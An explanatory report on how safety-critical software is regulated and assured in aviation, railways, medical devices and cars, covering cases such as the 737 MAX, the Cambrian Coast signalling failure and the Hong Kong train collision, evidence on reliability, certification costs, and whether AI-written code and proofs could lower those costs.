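Going back to an older version avoids most of that work, but only if the older version is safe, and the 737 MAX had no safe version of MCAS to return to. By August 2020 the FAA had spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing and testing Boeing's correction, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Requiring Key Boeing 737 MAX Design Changes* (2020). A new correction can also take years when the authority sees less urgency. In 2023, bird strikes on the engines of two Southwest Airlines MAX aircraft led to smoke on board, but the FAA decided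 against requiring immediate action, as Business Standard's *FAA will not require urgent 737 MAX engine action after bird strikes* reported. The manufacturers are developing software that would close a valve to limit the fumes, and AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* says installation across the fleet will finish in mid-2028.

### Who approves a change

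Airlines could remove L104 quickly partly because they knew exactly which aircraft had it. Each version of the ELAC has its own part number, and EASA's directive lists them. General Motors had more trouble tracing faulty ignition switches that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a better switch but kept the old part number, so investigators who compared older and newer cars could not see what had changed. GM did not begin its recall until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. An unrecorded software change would be even harder to find than this mechanical one, because the two versions would look identical from outside.

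Industries also differ in who decides whether a change needs outside approval. An aviation authority must approve major design changes, while an approved manufacturer can usually handle minor ones itself. The maker of a medical device decides whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the company generally needs a new FDA clearance. Otherwise, it keeps a written explanation that an inspector may later read. The company may underestimate a change's effect, which is also a weakness of the EU's rule for railway changes.

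Cars now receive many software updates over the air, without a visit to a garage. UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires the carmaker to have an approved process for managing updates. The carmaker must record which software each car has, protect updates from tampering and check whether an update affects any function that the authorities have approved. If it does, the carmaker may need a new approval before sending it. The United States has no such rule, so a carmaker can send an update without prior approval, but it must still declare a recall if the update corrects a safety defect.

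Over-the-air updates can correct a whole fleet in days, but they can spread a fault just as fast. In October 2021 Tesla sent test drivers a new version of its driver-assistance software that could make cars brake suddenly for no reason. Tesla withdrew it within about a day, sent out a corrected version and recalled 11,704 cars. A fast correction may also be inadequate. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an over-the-air update that added stronger warnings for drivers who stopped paying attention while using Autopilot. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing.

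## How reliable the regulated software has been

Emergency directives and recalls show that regulated software sometimes fails in service. How often it fails is harder to establish, because industries track failures differently. Aviation counts crashes and incidents, railways investigate individual cases, and the figures for medical devices and cars are mostly recall counts.

### Aircraft crashes and the meaning of "software error"

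Rushby reported in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) made the same claim about crashes that destroyed the aircraft, for a world fleet of more than 22,000 jets. If each jet flew 3,000 hours a year, that fleet would log a billion hours in about 15 years. By the formula for failure-free tests, a billion hours without such a crash would put the rate below about three per billion hours, with 95 per cent confidence. But this rate is an average over all the programs in the fleet, and any one of them could be much less reliable.

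The claim was already debatable when Rushby made it. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind, much like the hypothetical aircraft whose thrust reversers stayed shut. Its software took several seconds to detect the landing, and until then it kept the reversers and spoilers, which help an aircraft brake, from deploying. The A320 ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Investigators put most of the blame on the crew's decisions. Daniels cites the accident as an example of software that met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. The two 737 MAX crashes also fit that description.

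| What counts as a software crash | Passenger crashes |
|---|---|
| The code did not do what its requirements called for | None known |
| The code met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe | At least three: Warsaw in 1993 (2 deaths) and the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 (346 deaths) |

By 2026, when Levy and Perl repeat the claim, it holds only under the narrower definition. That definition is fair for judging DO-178C, which is meant to ensure that software meets its requirements. Anyone who cites aircraft as proof that regulation makes software safe needs the wider definition, which also counts mistakes in the requirements, because those can kill passengers too.

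Three crashes in more than 30 years is still very few, and software also prevents crashes. Rushby credits software with the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety, a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. The system has largely eliminated such accidents, which used to cause half of all aviation deaths.

### Rushby's estimate of the failure rate

Crash counts are a poor measure of software reliability, because most crashes have other causes and crews can often recover from a software failure. In 2005, technical or maintenance problems of any kind contributed to only 11 of the world's 34 fatal accidents, according to Bond (2006), in *Aircraft System Safety*. Rushby therefore looks at less serious incidents too. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched unexpectedly after its software mishandled a sensor fault, and the pilot disconnected the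 autopilot and landed normally. In May 2009, a Boeing 747 taking off from Johannesburg retracted its slats, the movable front edges of the wings that add lift, because of false signals that its thrust reversers had unlatched. The Qantas A330 upset of 2008 caused serious injuries.

The software in these events had flown far less than a billion hours. Rushby concludes that recent aircraft software may fail about once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), or more often. That rate is a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures, although none of these failures was catastrophic.

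He then asks what DO-178B, the edition then in force, must have achieved to produce such a rate. His starting point is the formula introduced earlier for software that may be "perfect":

P(software fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails | imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to 1. On that assumption, Level A software would fail less than once in a billion hours only if DO-178B reduced the chance of a dangerous design error to about one in a billion, and Rushby does not believe it does.

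His alternative gives some credit to the enormous amount of testing that complete systems and aircraft undergo. He finds it plausible that this testing holds the second factor below 10⁻³, even though developers do not claim it as evidence under DO-178B. By the formula for failure-free tests, about 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough. DO-178B then only has to keep the chance of a dangerous design error to about one in 10,000:

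10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

Rushby acknowledges that this is a simplification, because the formula strictly applies to a single use of the software, not to an hour of flight.

The estimate offers one explanation of how evidence of correctness can support a failure rate. Reviews, traceability and proofs can make a design error less likely, which lowers the first factor, even though they do not measure how often software fails. If the extra work at Level A cut the chance of such an error from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the same testing would give an estimated failure rate a hundred times lower, which matches the difference between the limits for Levels B and A.

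"Perfect" is a stricter standard than "correct", because perfect software must meet the requirements it should have had. MCAS met the requirements it was given but was still imperfect. Evidence that code matches its requirements therefore lowers only part of the first factor.

### The whole life of a fleet

Certification has to give confidence about decades of flights, and Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, extended the estimate to cover them:

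P(no failure in n flights) = P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − p)ⁿ

The A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights and could easily reach 100 million. Faulty software with a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on each flight would have less than a one-in-20,000 chance of completing 100 million flights without a failure. But if careful development justifies 99 per cent confidence that the software is fault-free, the chance that it never fails is at least 99 per cent, however many flights it makes.

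Regulators also want some protection in case the software does have a fault. Flight tests before approval might provide only a thousand flights, far too few to support a prediction for the life of the fleet. Rushby and colleagues answer that the tests need to support only the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. This argument works only if the fleet grows gradually and failures are reliably reported.

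The theory is persuasive, but its numbers are guesses. Any two factors that multiply to 10⁻⁷ would fit the known incidents equally well. For example, if authorities had approved a thousand Level A programs and four contained a dangerous design error, the first factor would be one in 250, 40 times Rushby's figure, and the second would have to be 40 times smaller.

There is also little evidence that the higher levels deliver the improvement the theory requires. Daniels wrote in 2014 that no public data existed on the defect rate at Level A or on how the levels differed. He cited one analysis of code from the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft, which found no significant difference between Levels A and B in the rate of anomalies. He proposed having two teams check an existing program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to different levels and compare the defects they found with the effort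 they spent.

The software's past reliability may not last. Rushby notes that flight software has doubled in size about every two years, and he expects failures to grow just as quickly if the number of faults per line stays the same.

### The Cambrian Coast line

There is less statistical evidence about railway software than about aviation software. Britain introduced a standard form for reporting signalling failures in 2008, but its categories for the newest European signalling system were blank, and remained blank when a new standard replaced it in 2016. Much of what outsiders know comes from investigations of individual failures, such as the missing speed limits on the Cambrian Coast line in October 2017.

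The European specification for that signalling allows a dangerous speed error about twice in a billion hours per train, which corresponds to SIL 4. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the official investigation, explains why the system fell short. The main signalling computer was designed to SIL 4 but kept temporary speed limits in memory that a restart erased. A second system, GEST, then had to reload them, but it was designed only to SIL 2, which tolerates dangerous failures a hundred times as often. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, meant to make up for the lower standard by having signallers compare the limits on a screen with a printed list before letting trains run again.

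This check could work only if the screen showed what the main computer had received. But the same part of GEST's program both reloaded the limits and updated the screen. When that part stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, the trains received no limits and the screen kept showing the old ones. The button for resuming service, which should have stayed locked, also became available, so nothing the signallers had to check would have revealed the fault.

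RAIB found mistakes at almost every stage of assurance:

- **Requirements:** Nobody had written down that the screen needed a separate source of data, so the programmers in Spain probably did not know.
- **Hazard analysis:** Engineers had considered the danger of a wrong display but did not notice that one software failure could cause both problems.
- **Safety case:** Ansaldo relied on documents for a French high-speed line whose design was unfinished. The French project later moved the speed limits to permanent memory, which would have prevented the Welsh failure, but the Cambrian system kept the old design.
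- **Independent assessment:** Lloyd's Register Rail objected, in its most serious category of comment, that it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. It withdrew the objection after receiving a review by the French railway SNCF.

Network Rail, which owns the line, also reviewed the documents and missed the problem. RAIB thought Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine them rigorously.

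The case also shows how poor reliability can weaken safety. The main computer was restarting itself 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. Most of its failures only delayed trains. But every restart erased the speed limits, which GEST and the signallers then had to restore.

Correcting the wider process took years. Stewart (2024), of the rail regulator ORR, reported that the last two of RAIB's five recommendations were closed, more than six years after the failure. One of them was that Network Rail should learn more from failures of this kind of software.

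### The Hong Kong collision

A programming error in a new signalling system caused a train crash in Hong Kong, but the system had not yet carried passengers. At 2.44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, the operator, MTR, was using 34 trains to rehearse a failure of the new signalling on the Tsuen Wan line. Two of them collided on a crossover at Central station while travelling at 19 and 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. The technical details come from the *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD).

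Signalling of this kind usually has one main computer and one standby that holds the same data. MTR had asked for a third, to keep trains running if both failed. The third computer received only part of the data, so that one bad piece of data could not disable all three. When it took over, it had to rebuild the rest, including the list of places where two trains' routes conflict. Because of an error in a July 2017 software change, it never ran that step. The crossover was missing from its list, so the automatic protection let both trains enter.

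Unlike in the aircraft cases, the code here did not do what its designers intended. The documents also failed to mention that the third computer would have to rebuild the list of conflicts, which made the error harder for the checkers to find. The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, had not fully covered the third computer in its risk assessment or simulated its takeover as thoroughly as it could have. EMSD's consultants concluded that the development did not comply with EN 50128 and EN 50129, the railway standards that the contract required.

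The independent assessor had warned MTR in October 2018 about weaknesses in the contractor's safety process. In February and March 2019 it added that it did not believe the system fully met the standards, and that potentially unsafe faults were still turning up in the core software after that software had been certified. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the rehearsals. The assessor's job was to judge whether the system was safe for passengers, not whether it was safe to test with real trains.

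It is partly fair to call this a success for the regime, since testing exposed the error before any passenger was at risk. However, the contractor had already produced a safety case and safety certificate, and it was luck that the collision was no worse. EMSD's consultants thought that an independent software audit planned for February might have missed the error. The assessor did not find it either, but was right to distrust software that came from such a poor process.

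### Medical devices: shares of recalls

Researchers often measure the reliability of medical software by its share of recalls. The best-known early study is by Alemzadeh and colleagues (2013), and *Evidence-based clinical engineering* summarises its results. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* covers part of the same period. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) compared AI-enabled devices with others that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 AI-enabled devices.

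| Study | Recalls | Due to software | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2006–2011 | 5,294 | about 770 | 15% |
| *Security and Privacy Qualities*, January 2009–May 2011 | 1,845 | 279 | 15% |
| Chen and colleagues, devices without AI | 43,100 | 3,715 | 9% |
| Chen and colleagues, AI-enabled devices | 162 | 75 | 46% |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, AI-enabled devices | 113 | 85 | 75% |

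The fall from 15 to 9 per cent does not show that medical software has improved. Chen and colleagues used the cause recorded in the FDA's database, and 39 per cent of the recalls of devices without AI were listed as "other", "device design" or "under investigation". Some of those may have involved software. The share could also have fallen because faulty packaging or parts caused more recalls.

The high shares for AI-enabled devices are also easy to misread, because many of these devices consist largely of software and so are often recalled for software problems. Chen and colleagues' figures give about 18 recalls per 100 AI-enabled devices, compared with 26 per 100 other devices. This doesn't show that AI-enabled devices are safer, because many are recent and have had less time to be recalled.

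Hardware causes more of the most serious infusion pump recalls than software does. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* attributes 45 of 65 device faults to hardware and 17 to software. None of these studies can show how likely a pump's software is to harm a patient. That would require knowing how many hours or treatments the pump was used for, and having a complete count of failures, many of which hospitals miss or do not report.

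### Cars: why recalls are a poor measure

A car recall is usually measured by the number of vehicles that might have a defect, which may be far larger than the number that ever fail. Tesla's 2021 recall over sudden braking covered 11,704 cars. Early in 2024 the company recalled about 2.2 million cars because the lettering on some warning lights was too small. The later recall was almost 200 times as large, but sudden braking is the more dangerous fault.

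Software recalls can increase while safety improves. Carmakers can now correct many faults over the air, so a recall costs them less and they have less reason to resist one. Cars also have more software than they used to, and some of it, such as automatic braking, prevents crashes. Conversely, a low number of recalls may mean that a company has not recognised a defect, as happened for years with General Motors' ignition switches.

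Deaths caused by software would be a better measure, but they are hard to identify. NASA and Michael Barr's team both studied Toyota's throttle software and still disagreed about basic facts.

One measure of reliability is easier to obtain for self-driving cars, because the software does the driving and its developer can count the miles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) estimates their safety as the probability of a fatal event per mile. It assumes that this probability cannot be zero, because the software relies on imperfect machine learning. Rushby's first factor is then 1. Careful development can no longer support a claim that the software will never fail, so confidence has to come from evidence about how rarely it fails.

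### Comparing the four records

Aircraft have the strongest evidence by some distance, followed by railways, medical devices and cars.

| | What the evidence consists of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aircraft | Independently investigated accidents, set against a known amount of flying | The result depends on whether unsafe requirements count as software errors |
| 2. Railways | Detailed investigations and a few long records of use, such as line 14's | Few totals, so nobody can tell how typical the cases are |
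| 3. Medical devices | Tens of thousands of recalls with recorded causes | Missing reports and no measure of use |
| 4. Cars | Recalls, lawsuits and occasional investigations | Little agreement on which crashes software caused |

How to rank railways and medical devices against each other is debatable, since there is much more data on medical devices. But a thorough investigation can establish what the software did, whereas a recall may be recorded before anyone knows the cause.

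None of these records can be compared directly with those of ordinary commercial software. Companies that sell payroll systems or office programs do not have to report every failure, and there is no agreed way to count the failures they do report. CrowdStrike's update in July 2024 could count as one failure, for the one faulty file, or as 8.5 million, for the machines that crashed. A payroll error and an aircraft upset also differ too much in severity to count equally.

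Faults per line of code is not a reliable way to compare how often programs fail. A fault may never cause a failure, and faults differ enormously in how often they do, so two programs with the same number of faults can have very different failure rates. In the C-130J analysis that Daniels cites, code in the best programming language had one anomaly for every 250 lines. That seems like a lot for an aircraft, but it does not show how often the software failed.

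A rough comparison with office software is still possible. If the 22,000 jets that Daniels counted each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would fly 66 million hours in total. If their software caused a dangerous upset even once in 100,000 hours, there would be about 660 upsets a year, and investigators could hardly overlook them. An office program that failed at that rate would run continuously for more than 11 years between crashes, on average.

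## What the regimes cost

Companies that sell office software could copy aviation's methods, but very few do, largely because of the cost. Producing the evidence takes a lot of labour, and companies may also have to pay fees and wait years for approval. Some useful safety equipment never reaches the market because certifying it would cost more than it could earn.

### Lines of code per day

A 2009 report from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated the cost of certifying a new communications platform for aircraft. It included a chart, based on industry experience, of how many lines of code a developer completes per day at each software level. The rates are low because they include the time spent on requirements, reviews and tests. The last column below converts these rates into the labour needed for 100,000 lines, at 220 working days a year.

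| Software level | Lines per person per day | Person-years for 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 38–152 |
| B | 8–20 | 23–57 |
| C | 15–40 | 11–30 |
| D | 25–64 | 7–18 |

By these figures, Level A software takes five to eight times as much labour as Level D. The report is no longer on Eurocontrol's website, so it is hard to check where the chart's numbers came from. It also contained other, less pessimistic cost models.

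A real project supports the Level A range. A Brazilian company finished a fly-by-wire flight-control program in 2017 after 270,560 hours of work on about 170,000 lines. That is five lines per eight-hour day, or about 90 person-years for 100,000 lines, even though the team used a tool to generate some of the code. The company had planned for 31 months, based on a standard estimating formula. The project took 54 months and 42 per cent more labour than planned, probably because the formula made no allowance for the reviews and coverage analysis that DO-178C calls for.

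Vendors' figures are much lower. Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* puts the cost of Level D at only 15 per cent above that of ordinary financial or consumer software, and Level C at 35 per cent above Level D. He calls the difference between Levels A and B "quite minor", whereas Eurocontrol's ranges suggest that Level A takes roughly twice the labour of Level B. Hilderman's company sells DO-178C training and consulting, so it gains if customers believe that certification is affordable with expert help. His numbers are also hard to reconcile. Together, the two increases would make Level C about 55 per cent more expensive than ordinary software, but he puts the cost of the standard as a whole at 25 to 40 per cent. The Eurocontrol and Brazilian figures deserve more weight, because Eurocontrol did not sell training and the Brazilian figures come from records of hours worked.

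The labour matters less when more products share it. If a person-year costs $200,000, then 100,000 lines of Level A software cost about $8 million to $30 million. That is at most about $5,000 per aircraft when spread over 6,000 airliners, but $15,000 to $60,000 when spread over 500 small aircraft, which could easily be more than the owner would pay for the equipment.

Carmakers can spread the cost over far more vehicles, but there is little public evidence on how much each ASIL adds. Solcept, a Swiss engineering company that sells this kind of development, groups ASIL D with aircraft Levels A and B, and is unsure whether ASIL C belongs there too. If ASIL D cost as much as Level A, 100,000 lines of code would add $8 to $30 per car over a million cars. The figure is probably lower, since ISO 26262 is less strict about evidence. Carmakers also keep the most critical functions separate from the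 rest, so they do not have to develop the entertainment system to the same level as the steering.

### Fees and approval costs for medical devices

The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists the fees that manufacturers pay the agency, which took effect on 1 October 2026.

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 |
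| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Most manufacturers also pay $13,785 a year to register each site. The application fees rose 10 per cent from the previous year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Many applicants pay the lower rate for small businesses. In the 2025 financial year, 51 per cent of companies submitting a 510(k) and 81 per cent of those using the De Novo route qualified, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*.

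The total cost of approval is far larger and much more disputed. Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed 204 companies for *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (2010) and reported that bringing a 510(k) device to market cost an average of $31 million, of which $24 million went on activities linked to the FDA. For a device that needed premarket approval, the total was $94 million, with $75 million linked to the FDA.

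Associations of device makers and venture capitalists supported the survey, and both groups would gain from lighter regulation. Makower was a partner in a venture capital firm and told a Senate committee that he had founded 11 device companies (Makower, 2025). The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the survey data, but the companies supplied the figures themselves while the federal government was reviewing the rules.

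*Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US* (Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues, 2022) put the average cost of developing a complex, high-risk device at $54 million, including $1.9 million for the FDA's review. The total rises to $522 million when it includes failed projects and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, and the review then accounts for 0.5 per cent. Some of the paper's authors worked for the US health department, which includes the FDA.

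The two studies disagree mainly about what counts as a cost of regulation. In the later study, trials on patients cost $32 million per device. Manufacturers would run some of these trials anyway, because doctors and insurers want evidence that a device works, but they run others only because the FDA requires them. Regulation therefore costs between $1.9 million per device, for the review alone, and about $34 million, for the review and all the trials. The 0.5 per cent figure understates the cost of regulation, and Makower and colleagues' 80 per cent probably overstates it. Neither study separates the cost of the software from that of the rest of the device.

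Regulatory clearance and approval also take time. The companies in the 2010 survey waited an average of ten months for clearance after filing a 510(k). Those that first discussed a clinical study with the FDA needed 31 months from that first contact. Premarket approval took 54 months from first contact, compared with 11 months for approval in Europe. Sertkaya and colleagues measured only the review and found an average of 17.4 months for complex devices approved between 2013 and 2018. The FDA has reported meeting, or being on track to meet, 46 of its 48 performance goals for 2023 to 2025, but those goals do not cover the years a company may spend gathering evidence before it applies.

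Makower and colleagues reported that American patients got new devices two years later than patients elsewhere, and found no evidence that Europe's faster system was less safe. But Europe tightened its rules in 2017, partly because of a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

### Whether lighter rules make devices less safe

We can judge these costs better by looking at what happens when a regulator removes some of them. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it did not.

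When the FDA moved devices such as soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions to the agency rose by 140 to 315 per cent compared with control groups. When it moved simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, 72 per cent more new companies entered the market. The price of outpatient procedures that used those products fell by 32 per cent.

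Serious injuries and other severe events did not rise significantly after the first kind of change, and they fell after the second. Rogers attributes part of the fall to lawsuits. When their devices moved to Class I, manufacturers lost the legal defence that FDA clearance had given them, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large companies, which are less able than small ones to escape a big damages award by going bankrupt.

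This is good evidence that liability can sometimes replace advance approval at a lower cost. The evidence covers established products whose dangers were well known, and Rogers finds that loosening the rules too early can increase risk. The study also relies on injury reports, and many injuries are never reported to the FDA. A court can understand a split tube more easily than a rare software fault, so the result may not apply to complex software.

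### Positive train control

Regulators can also require a safety system that costs far more than the accidents it prevents. Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train that is about to exceed a speed limit, hit another train or enter a section of track without permission. In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The driver had apparently been texting. Congress made PTC compulsory on many lines the following month.

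The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then estimated the costs and benefits over 20 years. *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010), a review by GAO, the congressional audit office, gives the results. The two columns discount future money at different rates.

| | 3 per cent discount rate | 7 per cent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
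| Benefits | $674 million | $440 million |

The FRA thus expected the system to cost about 20 times as much as it was worth. In a 2013 review, GAO agreed that the costs probably outweighed the safety benefits but had little confidence in the exact figures, since some of the data were up to ten years old. The FRA had also left out any savings from running trains more efficiently, because it did not know whether or when they would appear.

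Those savings could change the answer. Resor, Smith and Patel, in *Positive Train Control*, had estimated a cost of $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion and annual benefits of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion. Most of those benefits must have come from better operations, because the FRA's total estimate for safety was much smaller. The railways' association disputed that the savings would be substantial, Progressive Railroading (2010) reported. The association had an interest in making the requirement look expensive, but it was right about the cost. By 2018 the FRA's estimate was about $14 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, more than three times Resor and colleagues' upper figure.

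Passengers and taxpayers also bear running costs. In GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024), 17 commuter railways estimated what they spent to operate and maintain PTC. The median estimate was about 4 per cent of total operating costs, and 15 of the 17 expected to spend more in later years.

The $14 billion might have saved more lives elsewhere. Of the 7,695 people who died on or around American railways in the ten years to February 2016, only 75 were passengers, and 95 per cent were trespassers or people killed at level crossings, whom PTC does not protect. But the NTSB thought PTC could have prevented 22 accidents between 2008 and 2018, and *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic kinds of accident since late 2020. A ten-year average may understate the danger from rare disasters. A collision in 2005 released chlorine gas that killed nine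 people and forced 5,400 to leave their homes, and the same leak in a large city could have been far worse.

Most of the money was spent on equipment for trains and track, so the total overstates the cost of assuring the software. The deadline made installing that equipment more expensive. Railways told GAO that they had begun fitting locomotives before the software was ready, which took more labour and kept the locomotives out of service longer. Congress later moved the deadline from 2015 to 2018, with extensions to 2020.

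### Delay and missing safety equipment

An expensive rule can make people less safe if it prices them out of a safer option. The FRA made this argument in 1998, when it declined to require automatic train control on every passenger line. It feared that railways would cut services and passengers would switch to more dangerous transport. Ten years later, the track at Chatsworth still had no automatic protection, reportedly in part because of the cost of also equipping freight locomotives.

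Small aircraft had a similar problem. An angle-of-attack indicator shows pilots how close they are to a stall, and loss of control is the leading cause of fatal accidents in these aircraft. But for years, manufacturers had to certify the indicator in much the same way as equipment required for flight. Owners of home-built aircraft, which are exempt from most certification, could buy similar instruments for much less. In 2014 the FAA let manufacturers apply for approval with a letter stating that they had built the indicator to an industry standard. In 2016 it simplified approval for other optional safety equipment whose failure would cause little danger. In 2017 it replaced many detailed design rules for small aircraft with broader safety goals.

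The FAA's change makes sense because without a less thoroughly checked indicator, pilots would often have had none. A false reading could still mislead a pilot, but an optional display cannot move the tail as MCAS did.

The argument over airliner certification is mostly about time. On 30 September 2026 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for faster certification and warned that the country could fall behind China. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification* that the smallest 737 MAX, the MAX 7, was certified in August after more than eight years, and that Boeing's 777X is over five years late. In June the FAA had proposed turning frequently granted exemptions and special conditions into ordinary rules, so that applicants would not have to negotiate them each time.

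The proposal could save work without weakening any safety requirement, because the FAA has already accepted the same solutions many times. But the delays to these two aircraft are poor evidence that certification is too slow. Congress and the FAA scrutinized Boeing more closely after the two 737 MAX crashes, and the MAX 7 also had to wait for a fix to an engine anti-icing system that could overheat.

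### Whether AI lowers the bill

AI has made writing code much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the AI model Claude as it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, more than 800,000 lines, in three and a half months. GitHub's AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line before salaries. At $200,000 per person-year, Eurocontrol's Level A rates imply $75 to $300 a line.

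That comparison exaggerates the possible saving. Neither program had to meet DO-178C, and both teams had a working program to copy, which settled most questions about what the new one should do. Writing code is also a small part of the work at Level A, where 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification.

Proof may be a better use of AI. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar effort on the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents finished in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

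Nobody has to trust the AI that finds such a proof, because a much simpler program checks every step. An aircraft developer could therefore use an AI model to search for proofs and qualify only the checker. Replacing human reviewers with AI would be riskier, because many Level A objectives require an independent check, and a model that reviews code written by another copy of itself may miss the same faults that the copy missed.

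For the Canarsie line in New York, turning the safety requirements into mathematics took 28 of the 55 person-months that Mentré reported. If AI did all the refining, proving and testing, a similar project might take about half the labor. AI could also draft the mathematics, but someone who knows the railway would still have to decide whether the draft was right.

Faster programming would hardly change some other costs, such as those of clinical trials. The main trial of a complex medical device lasts 57 months on average and enrols 565 patients, and researchers would still have to wait to see whether patients recover or fall ill.

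Cheaper proof does not by itself correct a wrong requirement, because a proof shows only that the program meets its requirements. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning long before anyone proved it, whereas the requirements for an aircraft are much longer and depend on facts about runways, sensors and people. Even if Boeing had proved that MCAS met all its requirements, the software would still have relied on a single sensor.

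AI could also make it cheaper to search for bad requirements, but the search would cover only what engineers put into their model of the aircraft and its crew. For MCAS, they would have needed to know how quickly pilots respond when several alarms go off at once. To learn that, Boeing would have had to put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and set off the alarms.

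## Which conditions made the regimes workable

Aircraft makers spend heavily on assurance, and their software has rarely contributed to a fatal crash, but the spending may not be the main reason. Manufacturers and airlines had other motives for avoiding crashes, and aircraft may suit this kind of regulation. The cause matters to other industries that want to copy the regime, because they can adopt its standards much more easily than they can reproduce the conditions in which it worked.

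### Standards that collect experience

Rushby thinks the DO-178B guidelines probably worked because they drew on experience, including the lessons of past accidents, and companies applied them diligently. The committees that revise the guidelines must by law meet in public, so manufacturers, suppliers, regulators and outside experts can all contribute.

However, the guidelines do not explain how the required evidence shows that an aircraft is safe. Rushby warns that a standard may demand too much work on one part of an unusual system and too little on another, and that nobody may notice as long as the developer supplies the required evidence. In a safety case, like those for European railway signalling, the developer has to write out the argument that the system is safe. This does not guarantee safety either. A review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found that its safety case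 was worthless.

### How little evidence supports certification

The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) found very little evidence that certification makes software more dependable. It describes the record of certification as mixed, with some schemes largely ineffective and others counterproductive. Some developers claim extraordinary dependability because they followed a prescribed process, and the report calls such claims "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

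One of the few direct tests, an analysis of military aircraft code, found no significant difference between Levels A and B. The certified code still contained many serious anomalies that affected safety. Ladkin (2011), in *Dependable Software*, reports that the worst code had one defect per ten lines. The committee also cites a survey about MC/DC, the expensive coverage measure required at Level A. In it, 59 per cent of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors and 12 per cent said it never did. Rushby could reply that MC/DC also forces developers to write detailed requirements, which might prevent errors that the respondents never saw.

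Certification failed more clearly in computer security. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying the security of software. Evaluators mostly examine a product's security features, such as its access controls, although attackers look for weaknesses anywhere in the product. The committee compares this approach to judging a building's security by its door locks. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated, and the work continued for about three years after the product went on sale. Microsoft's engineers developed its successor, Windows Server 2003, by considering likely attacks and using tools to search the code for errors. Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000, even before anyone had evaluated it.

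This is only one comparison, and a committee member from Microsoft took part in it. But it shows that a company can pay for certification, pass, and still sell a product with many dangerous faults, because the evaluators were checking the wrong things.

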